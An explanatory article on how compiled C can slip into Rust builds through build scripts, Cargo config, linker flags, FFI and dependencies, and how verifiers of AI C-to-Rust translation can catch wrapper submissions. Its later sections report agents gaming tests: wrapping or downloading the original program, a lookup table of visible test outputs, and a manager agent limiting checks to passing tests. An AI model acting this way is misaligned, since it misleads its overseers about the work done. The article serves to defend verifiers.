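# Native C code in Rust builds: how build scripts and linker directives can carry it, and which settings block it

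## How Cargo, rustc and the linker turn source files into a program

The Rust compiler rejects most of the memory errors that C lets through, which is the usual reason for translating an old C program into Rust. An AI system can do the translating, and the obvious way to reward it is by testing the result. A verifier (an automatic procedure that builds, checks and tests each submission) runs the Rust program and compares its output with that of the original C program, the reference implementation. But compiling the C is much easier than translating it. Rust can call C functions, and Cargo, the tool that builds Rust projects, can compile C during the build. So a submission can consist of the original C under a thin layer of Rust and still pass every test of behaviour. To keep out such a wrapper submission, whoever sets the acceptance criteria has to know where a build can pick up native code,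 meaning machine code that did not come from compiling the submission's Rust source.

### A checksum in C and in Rust

One small function will do as an example from here on. Adler-32 is a checksum, a short number that changes if the data behind it changes. Mark Adler wrote it in 1995, and it is part of the compression library zlib. It keeps two running sums. A starts at 1 and grows by the value of each byte; B starts at 0 and grows by the new value of A after each byte. Both wrap around at 65,521, the largest prime number below 2^16. The result is B × 65,536 + A, which puts B in the upper 16 bits and A in the lower 16. In C:

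```c
#include <stddef.h>
#include <stdint.h>

uint32_t adler32(const unsigned char *data, size_t len)
{
    uint32_t a = 1, b = 0;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < len; i++) {
        a = (a + data[i]) % 65521;
        b = (b + a) % 65521;
    }
    return (b << 16) | a;
}
```

For the input "Wikipedia", the first letter, W, has the code 87, so A goes from 1 to 88 and B from 0 to 88. The next letter, i, has the code 105 and raises A to 193 and B to 281. After all nine letters, A is 920 (0x398 in hexadecimal) and B is 4,582 (0x11E6), and the function returns 0x11E60398.

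An honest translation into Rust is just as short:

```rust
pub fn adler32(data: &[u8]) -> u32 {
    let (mut a, mut b) = (1u32, 0u32);
    for &byte in data {
        a = (a + u32::from(byte)) % 65521;
        b = (b + a) % 65521;
    }
    (b << 16) | a
}
```

"Wikipedia" is a weak test input because neither sum comes close to 65,521, so a translation that omits the wrap-around would still pass. A longer input would expose that mistake, but no input would reveal that a Rust function passes its bytes to the compiled C.

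### What happens before the compiler starts

Suppose the Rust function is in a package called `checksum`, which also contains a small program that prints a file's checksum. Someone runs `cargo build`.

Cargo first reads the manifest, `Cargo.toml`, which declares the package's targets, dependencies and build settings. The package name is the only field Cargo requires, according to Rust's *The Manifest Format*.

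Cargo also reads configuration files, which are easier to overlook and are documented in Rust's *Configuration*. It looks for `.cargo/config.toml` in the current directory, every parent directory and the user's own Cargo folder, and merges the files it finds. If two files give different values for the same simple setting, Cargo uses the value from the deeper directory. Environment variables override the files, and command-line settings override both. The files can choose a different compiler or linker, make Cargo call the compiler through another program, add compiler flags, or name a "runner" through which Cargo starts the finished program. A submission with its own `.cargo` folder can therefore change the build for anyone who runs Cargo inside it. Cargo also accepts the older file name `.cargo/config` and uses that file if both exist, so a verifier that inspects only `config.toml` may miss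 the settings Cargo uses.

Next, Cargo works out which packages the submission needs, including indirect dependencies, and downloads any that are missing. It then divides the job into units. According to Cargo's source code, each unit corresponds to one run of the compiler. Cargo arranges the units in a graph and starts with those that depend on nothing else, so a crate's dependencies are ready when Cargo reaches it. Before running each unit, Cargo checks a fingerprint to decide whether it can reuse the result of an earlier build. It stores these results in a directory named `target`. If a submission's `target` directory already contains files, Cargo might reuse them instead of compiling the source, so a verifier should start with an empty directory.

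Some packages have a build script, a Rust program usually named `build.rs`, which Cargo compiles and runs just before it builds the package. The script can do almost anything. Rust's *Build Scripts* lists compiling a bundled C library as the first use, and the example at the top of the chapter compiles a file called `hello.c` and links it into the package. Replacing that file with `adler32.c` would complete the C half of a wrapper submission. The script can also print instructions that Cargo turns into compiler flags. Cargo also runs any build scripts in the package's dependencies.

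### From source files to object files

Cargo then runs rustc, the Rust compiler, once for each crate. A crate is the unit that rustc compiles, either a library or a program. According to Rust's *Crates and source files*, each run starts from a single source file and loads other files as modules if the first one refers to them. The `checksum` package has two crates, the library containing `adler32` and the program that prints the result, so rustc runs twice.

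rustc parses the source text, checks the types and then runs the borrow checker, which analyses what parts of the program may read or change a piece of memory, and for how long. It then translates the code into the intermediate language of LLVM, a compiler toolkit, and LLVM turns that into machine code. Two details in Rust's *Overview of the compiler* matter for a verifier. The C compiler clang also uses LLVM's intermediate language, so C and Rust code share a common form well before compilation ends. And rustc borrow-checks every function in a crate, including those that nothing calls. A submission could contain a complete and correct Rust version of Adler-32, compile cleanly, and still get its answers from C.

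The machine code goes into object files, whose names end in `.o`. Each object file also holds a table of symbols, which are names attached to places in the code. The table lists the names that the file defines and the names that it needs from elsewhere. On Linux, the symbol for the C function above is `adler32`. The symbol for the Rust function is longer and includes a hash, because rustc encodes names to keep different crates, and different versions of one crate, apart. The `no_mangle` attribute turns off this encoding for a function that C code has to find by name.

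A static archive (`.a`) is a bundle of object files. Library crates are usually compiled to an rlib, Rust's own variant of the static archive, which adds information for later runs of rustc. Rust's *Linkage* explains that an rlib does not contain the other Rust crates it depends on. However, rustc can put native static archives directly into the rlib, so a file that looks like a compiled Rust library may also contain compiled C.

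### The foreign function interface

For Rust to call the C version, a crate first has to declare it:

```rust
unsafe extern "C" {
    fn adler32(data: *const u8, len: usize) -> u32;
}
```

This is the foreign function interface (FFI), the declarations and calling rules that let Rust and C call each other. The declaration has no body. It gives rustc the argument and result types, which rustc can't check against the C code, as Rust's *Foreign Function Interface* explains. Rustc also doesn't check that the function exists. When other code in the crate calls `adler32`, rustc writes an object file that lists the symbol as missing and continues.

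In the forum thread *Linking native C libraries*, a user described declaring a C function `add` in a library crate and being puzzled that the crate compiled without the C code. The program that used the crate compiled only after build scripts supplied the C library's name and the folder to search. Someone replied that rustc can only leave a foreign function's symbol for the linker to resolve.

### Linking

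The linker is a separate program that joins object files and libraries into one program. For each missing symbol, it looks for a file that defines the same name. According to that thread, all C symbols share one global namespace, and the linker checks neither their types nor whether they come from the expected source. It also doesn't distinguish between crates, so a declaration in the submission's own crate can be matched to a definition in an archive that an unrelated package supplied.

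On Linux and other Unix-like systems, rustc doesn't call the linker directly. It calls the C compiler, `cc` or `clang`, which then starts the linker with the flags needed to reach the system libraries, according to Rust's *Codegen Options*. Rakic (2025), in *Faster linking times with 1.90.0 stable on Linux using the LLD linker*, announced that Rust would use its own copy of the faster linker LLD by default on 64-bit x86 Linux from September 2025, but `cc` still starts it. Removing the C compiler from the build machine, the simplest countermeasure against native C code, would therefore also break ordinary Rust builds unless someone set up a different linker. Because ordinary builds call `cc` too, a call to it in the build log is weak evidence of native C code unless the call includes C source or an object file that rustc did not make.

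A verifier also can't require a program to contain no native code at all, because Rust links against the C standard library by default. On most targets the program loads that library when it starts, and on some, such as the musl variants of Linux, the linker copies it in. Rust's own standard library also usually arrives as precompiled crates. The honest Adler-32 program relies on these libraries too, so a workable rule has to allow them and focus on where the checksum code comes from.

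### What safe Rust promises

How a program is built matters even when its output is right, because the reason to translate code into Rust is the language's safety promise. Rust's *How Safe and Unsafe Interact* states it this way: "No matter what, Safe Rust can't cause Undefined Behavior." Undefined behaviour occurs when a program breaks a rule that the compiler relies on, for example by using memory it has already freed, or by letting two threads change the same data without coordination. The program may then crash, give wrong answers or be open to attack.

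The compiler can't check some useful operations, so Rust permits them only in code marked `unsafe`. There are five, including following a raw pointer and calling an unsafe function, and every ordinary C function counts as unsafe. The programmer, not the compiler, is responsible for memory safety in this code. Unsafe code isn't necessarily wrong, and the standard library has plenty of it behind safe functions.

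Rust's safety promise depends on code that the compiler has checked and unsafe code that people have written correctly. Rustc does not check the body of a C function. If a C function exhibits undefined behaviour, the whole program has undefined behaviour, including the Rust parts, according to a note in Rust's *Behavior considered undefined*. For example, the Rust version of Adler-32 takes a slice, which includes its length, so the loop cannot run past the end. The C version takes a pointer and a separate length, and if the length is too large, it reads whatever comes next in memory.

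A crate can hide all of this from the caller by putting the unsafe call inside a function that takes a slice and returns a number, with the same signature as a version written in Rust. This is normal, accepted practice for C libraries that nobody intends to translate, and Rust's FFI guide does it for the compression library snappy. A supposed translation that does this keeps all the memory bugs of the original. A crate can forbid unsafe code with a single line at the top of its source, but this does not restrict code that the linker adds from elsewhere.

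### Where native code can enter

Native C code can first enter the build before rustc has compiled any of the submission's own crates. A build script can compile C or unpack a precompiled file, and a configuration file can replace the compiler or the linker with another program. Procedural macros also belong to this stage because they are crates that rustc loads and runs on the build machine while it compiles other crates.

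The Rust source is the next place where native code can enter the build. It can declare foreign functions, as above, and attach an attribute that names the library to link. It can also contain assembly, the textual form of machine instructions, which a C compiler can produce from `adler32.c`.

A linker flag can add a precompiled object file or static archive to the program, so the submission needs no C source and the build compiles none. The native code can also define the program's entry point, because a Rust binary crate may omit its own `main` when another object file defines one.

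A submission's dependencies can do any of this too. By convention, a package whose name ends in `-sys` links to a native library, and many such packages look for the library on the system first and compile it from source if they don't find it. If a submission depended on a package that wraps zlib, the program would include zlib's C version of Adler-32 even if the submission's own files contained only Rust. Packages without the `-sys` suffix can also contain C.

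Finally, at run time, the program can load a dynamic library that was not part of the build, or start the original C program as a separate process and copy its output. Starting a process requires only a call to the standard library, with no unsafe code or FFI declaration in the submission, and the build log would show an ordinary Rust program.

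## What separates a translation from a wrapper around C

In a wrapper submission, machine code compiled from C, rather than from the submission's own Rust source, computes the answers that the tests compare. Unused code doesn't count, whether it is a leftover C file that no build step compiles or a correct Rust function that nothing calls. The `checksum` package, for example, is a wrapper if a C compiler produced the instructions that add up A and B, whether those instructions are in the program itself, in a library that it loads or in a second process that it starts.

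A submission that calls C code is a wrapper even if that code wasn't supplied with the task, so one that gets its checksum from zlib instead of the supplied `adler32.c` is still a wrapper. The definition also applies to each function separately. If the task is to translate ten functions, and a submission translates nine and links the C version of the tenth, it is a wrapper for the tenth.

### Why tests can't find a wrapper

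Differential testing means running two programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. It works well against mistakes. Suppose a translation gives the wrong answer on a fraction p of inputs, and the verifier picks n inputs at random. Each test misses the mistake with probability 1 − p, so all n tests miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this comes to 63%. With about 4,600 tests, it rises to 99%. For a wrapper around the same C, p is zero, so the result is zero for any n.

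An honest mistake can also have p = 0, as the missing wrap-around in Adler-32 does if no input is longer than 22 bytes. Better inputs would expose that mistake but not the wrapper, except perhaps where the C has undefined behaviour and the submission compiled it with a different compiler or settings.

If anything, tests favour the wrapper. Schesch and Ernst's *Agentic C to Rust translation* describes ACTOR, a system in which an off-the-shelf AI agent translates a C project and then tests its translation against the original. The best version of ACTOR failed 13 of 338 benchmark cases. Schesch and Ernst traced several of the failures they saw to oddities in the C. One C program wrote past the end of an array, which is undefined behaviour that no Rust program can be sure to reproduce. Others silently cut off long input, and the Rust version failed because it handled all of the input and so produced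 different output. They mention that calling the original C through FFI would get around the undefined behaviour but sacrifice safety. So if the pass rate is the only reward, a wrapper can beat the best genuine translator in their comparison.

Mathematical proof changes little here. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, compile both programs to LLVM's intermediate language. AI agents then write a proof that everything the Rust program can do is something the C program can do, and a proof checker verifies it. The method proved 486 of 519 translations correct and exposed three wrong ones that two earlier tools had missed. Unlike tests, the proof covers every input. But it is still about behaviour, and a wrapper that calls the original C behaves the same way. In practice the tool would probably fail on a wrapper,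 because it needs a model of every library function that the program calls and wouldn't have one for the submission's C, but the proof would succeed if someone supplied that model.

### Hard cases for the definition

"Tested behaviour" should mean the behaviour of the source files supplied for the task. The reference implementation also used the C library, and translating that library was not part of the task. Read literally, the definition would make any Rust program that prints a line on Linux a partial wrapper, because Rust's standard library relies on the C library. The libraries that every Rust program needs can go on an allowed list.

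The list needs one exception. If the C file to translate is a sorting routine, a submission that calls the C library's `qsort` is a wrapper, even though it links nothing unusual. Some translation projects avoid the problem by banning direct calls to the C library. A translation prompt in *Generative Compilation* (2026) forbids them along with unsafe blocks, and *From C to Idiomatic Rust* (Sartakov, 2026) rules out C functions such as `strlen`, `memcpy` and `malloc` in a finished translation. These rules apply only to the submission's own source, so Rust's standard library can still use C underneath.

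Compiler support routines also belong on the allowed list. LLVM replaces some operations with calls to small helper functions, for example to divide 128-bit integers on a processor that has no instruction for it. Even copying a slice in safe Rust often ends as a call to the C library's `memcpy`. The compiler adds these calls without the submitter choosing them. Building a few small programs that don't wrap C, using the same toolchain, is a reasonable way to find out which helpers to expect.

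Dependencies that bundle C are harder to judge. Suppose the task is to translate a program that compresses its log files with zlib. The original treated zlib as an outside library, and a submission that does the same may have translated every line it received. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) describes a translation system, *Rustine*, that could not avoid FFI when translating xzoom, because xzoom uses the X11 window library, which has no Rust equivalent. Zlib does have Rust replacements, so a task could require one. Allowing zlib and requiring a replacement are both defensible, but the acceptance criteria have to name the libraries that may stay in C. Bans on C-bundling dependencies can then enforce the choice.

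C2Rust raises a different difficulty. It is a rule-based translator that converts the syntax tree of a C program into Rust. For Adler-32, the result looks roughly like this:

```rust
pub unsafe extern "C" fn adler32(data: *const u8, len: usize) -> u32 {
    let mut a: u32 = 1;
    let mut b: u32 = 0;
    let mut i: usize = 0;
    while i < len {
        a = (a + *data.offset(i as isize) as u32) % 65521;
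        b = (b + a) % 65521;
        i += 1;
    }
    b << 16 | a
}
```

Rustc compiles all of this, so it isn't a wrapper, but it is no safer than the C because the loop still uses `len` without checking it. Sartakov writes that C2Rust "just generates C code in Rust syntax", though he finds the output a useful starting point and has an AI model rewrite it one function at a time. *Forcrat* (2025) points out that C2Rust also keeps each call to the C library as a foreign call, where a Rust programmer would use Rust's standard library. A project that wants to exclude such output needs a rule against unsafe code, because a rule against compiled C doesn't cover it.

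That rule can't replace the other one, because a wrapper may contain very little visible unsafe code. In *Crustify*, Momeu, Arvinte and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write safe Rust bindings for large parts of two C libraries, libgit2 and ffmpeg. These bindings are openly wrappers, meant for people who want to use a C library from Rust until someone translates it. Only 1.6% and 0.4% of the public functions in the interface meant for users are unsafe, although the C code still runs underneath. A verifier that graded submissions by their share of unsafe functions would rank these bindings far above C2Rust's output. The low share doesn't guarantee safety either, since the reviewing agents had to fix 8 defects in one set and 13 in the other that let Rust callers trigger undefined behaviour.

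C can also reach Rust through WebAssembly, a low-level instruction format that web browsers can run. Many C compilers can produce WebAssembly, and a tool named rWasm turns it into Rust. *VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) used this chain to make a trusted Rust version of each source program. It then checked an AI model's more readable translation against that version, using random inputs and a model checker, a tool that covers all inputs up to some limit. The trusted version follows the original instruction by instruction, and Yang and colleagues say it looks like assembly and is unreadable.

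Someone could submit that trusted version itself. It contains no compiled C and no unsafe code, and it gives the right answers. The original program's memory becomes one long Rust array of bytes, so a faulty write can still overwrite the program's own data but can't damage anything outside the array. This isn't a wrapper, and it might be a good solution for someone who only wants to contain an old program. It fails if the aim is maintainable code. DARPA's *TRACTOR*, a US defence research programme whose name stands for Translating All C to Rust, aims for the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer. No compiler setting can check for that, so somebody has to read the code or grade it some other way.

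### Mixing C and Rust during a translation

C in a build isn't always a sign of a wrapper. Good translators often mix the two languages on purpose while they work.

*SACTOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits a C program into types, global variables and functions, and translates each piece only after the pieces it depends on. It compiles each translated function into a shared library and rebuilds the remaining C against that library, so that the C code calls the Rust version. It then runs the whole program's tests and moves on only if they all pass. A second round removes unsafe code and C-style types. The new functions no longer fit their C callers, so SACTOR generates small adapters for the tests. Finally, it joins the pieces into one Rust program and tests that program again.

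This makes it easy to find the function that caused a failure. But the tests don't show how much of the program has been translated, because the mixed program passes before SACTOR has translated anything and should pass at every accepted step after that. Only the all-Rust build at the end shows that no C remains. On 50 programs from CRUST-Bench, a collection of C projects with Rust tests, the first round completed 32. Each of the other 18 could have left a working mixture of C and Rust, which a verifier that only ran the tests would have accepted.

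IDEAS, a translator from Intel, keeps the languages apart in a way that a verifier can use. According to the README that IntelLabs publishes with *IDEAS*, each library or program becomes three crates. For a library named `libchecksum`, they would be:

- `libchecksum-rs`, the translation, with a ban on unsafe code at the top of every module
- `libchecksum`, which offers the translation to C callers under the original function names
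- `libchecksum-sys`, which holds the original C and a build script that links the C and Rust together

As the translation advances, IDEAS removes the finished functions from the C file until it can drop the file entirely. A verifier that rejected every package with a C file or a build script would reject legitimate unfinished translations. Even a finished project may keep the `-sys` crate, since IDEAS can also put tests there that record what the original C does. The verifier only needs to delete that crate from a copy of the project and build the library that the task asked for. If the build fails, the library may still need the C.

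A build needs to pass tests as well as a check for C, because a translation without C can still be broken, just as a wrapper can pass the tests. In *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) used IDEAS to translate libgit2's command-line program, about 112,000 lines of C, without running tests along the way. The result compiled, had no unsafe blocks and would have passed a check for C, but `git blame` crashed immediately and several file-handling functions were empty stubs. A developer with an AI assistant took about eight hours to repair it enough to run the project's benchmark.

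### When the task asks for a C-compatible library

Schesch and Ernst tested ACTOR on 338 cases from TRACTOR. These cases require the Rust to have the same C-compatible interface as the original, so a C program must be able to load a translated library and call the same functions with the same arguments as before. The Rust therefore has to export its functions under their C names, follow C's calling rules and accept raw pointers.

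A Rust library that exports `adler32` lets C code call a Rust implementation, while one that imports `adler32` calls a C implementation. Only the import can bring C into the program, but both use `extern "C"`. If a task requires the library to export a function to C, a verifier that rejected any source containing `extern "C"` would reject every honest answer.

The interface also conflicts with normal Rust style. C2SaferRust, a tool that tidies up C2Rust's output, sometimes changes a raw pointer into a slice, which is better Rust but prevents the C test program from linking to it. When Schesch and Ernst had ACTOR translate libraries using its instructions for programs, only 4 of 149 passed, because the agent wrote idiomatic Rust that C couldn't call.

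The results show how much unsafe code the systems produced on these cases. ACTOR appears three times because it was run with three coding agents. SmartC2Rust translates a program in segments with an AI model and can't handle libraries without extra work.

| System | Cases passed (of 338) | Unsafe code |
|---|---|---|
| ACTOR with Kiro | 325 | 50% |
| ACTOR with Claude Code | 319 | 53% |
| ACTOR with Codex | 244 | 39% |
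| C2Rust | 204 | 70% |
| SmartC2Rust | 40 | 2% |

These percentages need caution because the article doesn't define them, and 128 of the 338 cases are configurations of one program, the digital-signature software SPHINCS+. SmartC2Rust's low figure covers only about 7,000 lines because it produced nothing for most of the benchmark. Still, half of the best translator's code was unsafe, even though its instructions for libraries were to use safe Rust internally where possible.

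Schesch and Ernst attribute most of this to the C interface. They counted 14,791 unsafe constructs in ACTOR's output. Preserving the interface directly accounts for 1,648, and 208 are external FFI calls, some to the C library and some between modules of the translation. About two thirds are raw-pointer types and pointer arithmetic, which they regard mostly as an indirect effect of the interface, because code that uses a raw pointer from C tends to be unsafe too. On CRUST-Bench, which requires Rust functions with no C interface, only about 1% of ACTOR's code was unsafe.

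CRUST-Bench contains different programs, so the comparison isn't clean, and SPHINCS+ suggests that the interface explains only part of the difference. With Kiro, ACTOR's translation of SPHINCS+ was 64% unsafe and passed in all 128 configurations. With Claude Code, the translation had the same interface but was 25% unsafe, and it passed in 116. The 12 failures came from copying too little data, such as 16 bytes out of 32, where the Kiro version handed on the raw pointer. Unsafe code made passing easier, but the interface didn't force ACTOR to use as much of it as the Kiro version did.

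### A safe core and a thin exporting crate

The way out is to put the translation in one crate and the C interface in another, as IDEAS does. The core crate uses ordinary Rust types and bans unsafe code. The exporting crate takes the arguments from C, converts them and calls the core. The safe `adler32` that takes a slice can be the core without any changes, and the exporting crate needs only this:

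```rust
#[unsafe(no_mangle)]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn adler32(data: *const u8, len: usize) -> u32 {
    let data: &[u8] = if len == 0 {
        &[]
    } else {
        unsafe { std::slice::from_raw_parts(data, len) }
    };
    checksum_core::adler32(data)
}
```

This arrangement works on more than toy examples. Arvinte and Cornelius ran IDEAS on 80 TRACTOR projects of 150 to 3,000 lines, chosen because they use the features of C that are hardest to make safe. With access to test results during translation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced translations that passed all their tests for 75 projects, and GPT-5.4 did so for 70. Arvinte and Cornelius consider unsafe code at the C boundary acceptable only until the rest of a codebase has moved to Rust. If the task requires a drop-in library, however, the exporting crate is part of the final product, and the verifier has to check it.

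The exporting crate can't ban unsafe code, partly because the export attribute itself violates the ban. But it doesn't need foreign declarations, link attributes, assembly or a build script, and it should depend only on the core and perhaps a crate of C type definitions. A verifier can reject anything beyond this.

The function signatures have to match the C header exactly, because the linker won't catch a wrong argument type and the function would misread its input. IDEAS generates each signature from the C code with the tool bindgen, lets the AI model fill in only the body, and rejects the answer if any byte of the signature has changed. A verifier could make the same comparison.

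In *ENCRUST* (Sim, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the body of each C-compatible function only converts the arguments and then makes one call to a safe function that does the real work. The `adler32` above fits that pattern. A program can check for it, and any loop or arithmetic in the exporting crate is a reason for a person to review the code.

The conversions still need careful review, because a mistake there can break memory safety for the whole library. The `if` in the example is necessary because the C version accepts a null pointer when the length is zero, while in Rust even an empty slice must not start from a null pointer. Sim and colleagues tell their AI model to always copy data from C and never take ownership of it, because Rust would otherwise free memory that the C side is still using. Converting a linked list or a tree can take a good deal of code, so the conversions are not always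 "thin". The crate also cannot check whether a C caller passed the right length.

The core needs checking too, especially its dependencies. Code that calls a safe binding of the kind Crustify generates needs no unsafe code of its own, so a core crate could ban unsafe code and still leave all the work to C through such a binding.

A verifier can also break the core on purpose, for example by making `checksum_core::adler32` always return 7, and rerun the tests. If they still pass, the answers are coming from somewhere else. If they fail, the core is involved, but the original function might only have been passing on a result from C.

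## What AI agents have done when asked to reimplement a program

AI agents take shortcuts of this kind. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which an agent has to rebuild a program without its source code, and much less comes from C-to-Rust translation.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) sets AI agents 200 tasks. In each one, the agent gets a compiled program and its documentation but no source code, and must write source code and a build script that produce a program with the same behavior. It can use any programming language. The original programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. Hidden tests, typically several hundred per task, compare the two programs. In May 2026, none of the nine models tested passed every test for any program. Stronger models have come out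 since, but the tasks were clearly hard enough to make cheating attractive.

In early trials, a few agents submitted a thin wrapper around the original program. Others identified the open-source project from the program's help text and downloaded its source code from GitHub. To find out how common this was, Yang and colleagues gave four models unrestricted internet access but told them in the prompt not to cheat. Nine AI judges (three copies each of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) checked the commands each agent had run for signs that it had looked up the source code or wrapped the original program. A task counted as cheating if at least five judges found either offence.

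The judges flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT 5 mini. GPT 5 mini's low rate might reflect how little it did rather than honesty. In the main experiment, it averaged 15 calls per task, compared with 475 for Sonnet 4.6.

For the three stronger models, looking up source code made up 79% to 95% of the offences, which leaves wrappers in fewer than a tenth of any model's tasks. A C-to-Rust translator is supposed to read the original source, so the headline rates mostly count something that is allowed in translation and can't be used to estimate how often translators submit wrappers. The true rate could be lower, or it could be higher because a translator already has the C code and only needs to compile it.

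The judges also disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks for the three stronger models. For example, while rebuilding the Rust program handlr, Sonnet 4.6 read the source of some libraries that Cargo had stored on the machine. Five judges called this cheating, while the other four said these were other people's libraries and not handlr itself. Most of the disagreement was over this sort of question, and a rule against compiled C leaves less room for it.

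Yang and colleagues concluded that they should block internet access altogether. They had first listed forbidden actions and penalised them afterwards, but this became what they call a "cat-and-mouse game", in which more capable models would, for example, fetch the source through a package manager such as Cargo instead of directly from GitHub.

They had a similar problem with files on the machine itself. At first they compiled each original program in the container where the agent would later work, then used AI-written scripts to delete the source. The scripts missed some build leftovers, which agents found. Now they compile the original elsewhere and copy in only the finished program, which the agent can run but not read. Before grading, they also delete any file identical to the original program.

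A C-to-Rust translator needs the C source, so it can't work under quite these conditions, but the verifier can still keep the C off the machine that builds the finished submission, which doesn't need it. The ProgramBench prompt also forbids agents to re-link prebuilt object files they find in their workspace, which is one way native code can get into a Rust build.

### Seven kinds of rule-breaking

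*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how agents cheat on ProgramBench. The prompt told agents not to copy the original's source or binary into their submission, not to use the internet, and to write an original program that neither derives from the reference program nor wraps it. Some agents downloaded source code anyway, so the internet ban was apparently not technically enforced.

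The experiment covered four models and a handful of tasks, mainly the file managers broot and nnn. Salle and colleagues excluded two further tasks, the Lua interpreters lua and luajit, from their main performance results because agents cheated on them so often. An AI judge found 96 runs that broke a rule. That count can't be converted to a rate without the total number of runs, but most runs by one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, contained a violation.

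The violations fell into seven categories, and a single run could involve several of them. Not all of them would matter in a translation task:

| What the agent did | In a C-to-Rust translation |
|---|---|
| Copied or downloaded the original source and built it | A wrapper, if that source is C |
| Bundled or linked a precompiled copy of the reference program or library | A wrapper |
| Started the reference program at run time and passed on its output | A wrapper |
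| Submitted a disguised copy of the reference program to get past the check for identical files | A wrapper |
| Wrote the program in another language, such as Python, behind a thin layer of Rust or C | Not a translation, and a wrapper if the other language is C |
| Looked up the original source for guidance | Allowed, since the task supplies the source |
| Reproduced the original source from memory | Not a wrapper, if the result is Rust |

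The first two rows are closest to the routes through a Cargo build. In ProgramBench, the agent writes the build script, so it can compile someone else's source directly. In a Rust package, it would need a `build.rs` or a linker setting to do the same. The judge recorded attempts, so a run counted even if the copied code didn't raise its score.

Hidden tests can expose some shortcuts that aren't in the table. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, each with some tests the agent could see and some it couldn't. When asked to write a C compiler, OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its "compiler" looked up the answers there, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. If it had called GCC each time instead, it would probably have passed both sets.

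Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler, 7,900 lines long, that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. But the search procedure around Codex kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it selected the table. Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits like this. Far more often, an agent's program failed hidden tests because features that worked separately didn't work together. Still, anyone who generates several translations and keeps the one with the best test score runs a similar risk, because if one of them is a wrapper, it is likely to score best.

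### Rules that exist only in the prompt

An AI agent can only work with a limited amount of text at a time. On a long task, the software around it has a model summarise the work so far, then replaces the earlier text with the summary. ProgramBench's rules appear once, in the first message, so the agent loses them unless each summary repeats them.

Salle and colleagues used another AI model to check which of the three rules each summary still contained. To test this judge, one of them labelled 110 summaries without seeing its verdicts. The two agreed closely, and where they differed, the judge had usually been too generous. These are the results for three of the models:

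| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

The models left out the rules despite summary-writing instructions to keep constraints that should persist. The omissions also accumulate, because each summary builds on the one before. On average, the first summary in a run omitted 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

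Something similar happens when people work with coding agents. In 44 real sessions, summaries lost 6% of the users' instructions about features to build, but 37% of their instructions about what not to do or touch, a category that would include "no FFI".

It is less clear whether agents then break the missing rules. Salle and colleagues followed each rule from one summary to the next in runs where the agent hadn't broken a rule before the first summary. Agents broke the rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) when the summary had dropped it, compared with 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) when the summary had kept it. All 26 violations were breaches of the internet ban. With so few violations, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.33), and they don't claim that dropped rules cause violations.

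None of the 26 involved a wrapper, because the agents that wrapped the original program did so before their first summary, when they still had the exact wording of the rule against it in context. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of the three at keeping the rules in its summaries, but 10 of its 12 rule-breaking runs broke one before the first summary, typically within about the first 30 steps of a run of about 1,400.

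By contrast, only 1 of the two GPT models' 21 rule-breaking runs broke a rule before the first summary, and most broke a rule after a summary had dropped it. This is weak evidence of forgetting, because almost every summary these models wrote dropped most of the rules, so nearly any later violation would have followed a dropped rule.

An agent may lose a rule given in its prompt, or it may ignore the rule, as happened with the wrappers. Losing the rule is common but hasn't clearly led to more violations. Repeating the rule in every summary would keep the agent from losing it, but not from ignoring it.

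Ordinary test scores can hide a lot of cheating. Across ProgramBench and a second benchmark, average scores were about the same however many summaries a run contained. But when Salle and colleagues gave every rule-breaking run a score of 0, runs with no summaries averaged 0.03 below the mean for their task, while runs with 32 or more averaged 0.28 below it. This doesn't show that summaries caused the cheating, because longer runs have both more summaries and more time to cheat.

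Some C-to-Rust evaluations depend on the prompt in the same way. *Generative Compilation* used 20 of the more complex projects in CRUST-Bench. Its prompt bans unsafe blocks and direct calls to the C library, and together these bans come close to a "no FFI" rule. The two main scores are the share of outputs with compiler errors and the share that pass the unit tests. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had a 62% pass rate with compiler feedback during generation.

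That figure would include any translation that broke the rule by calling C's `strlen`, which needs no build script or linker flag. There is no sign that the models did this, and they had fewer ways to cheat than an agent with a terminal, because a fixed program wrote their files to disk and ran the compiler. But neither score shows whether a translation followed the rule. Turning on the compiler's ban on unsafe code would enforce much of it.

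### What has happened in C-to-Rust translation

In at least one documented case, a C-to-Rust agent used the original program instead of translating it. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Reboot, a system of several AI agents. One agent translates, a second runs the tests and looks for cheating, a third reviews the code, and a manager directs them. Reboot first cuts the C program down to a minimal version and translates that, then restores the missing features a few at a time.

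To see whether this gradual approach helped, Wang and colleagues also ran the agents without it. One of the programs was pocketpy, an interpreter for a subset of Python, written in about 23,000 lines of C. The translating agent invoked the original C binary. This was caught, and the manager then steered the agent towards a real translation, but later decided that the task was too complex and gave up. The result passed 11 of 83 tests.

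Wang and colleagues then removed the option of giving up and tried again. This time the manager cheated by telling the testing and reviewing agents to check only the tests that already passed, which satisfied the rules about who had to do what without any real checking. As a safeguard, the system repeated the process at the end with a new manager, which did the same thing. The second attempt passed 50 of 83 tests.

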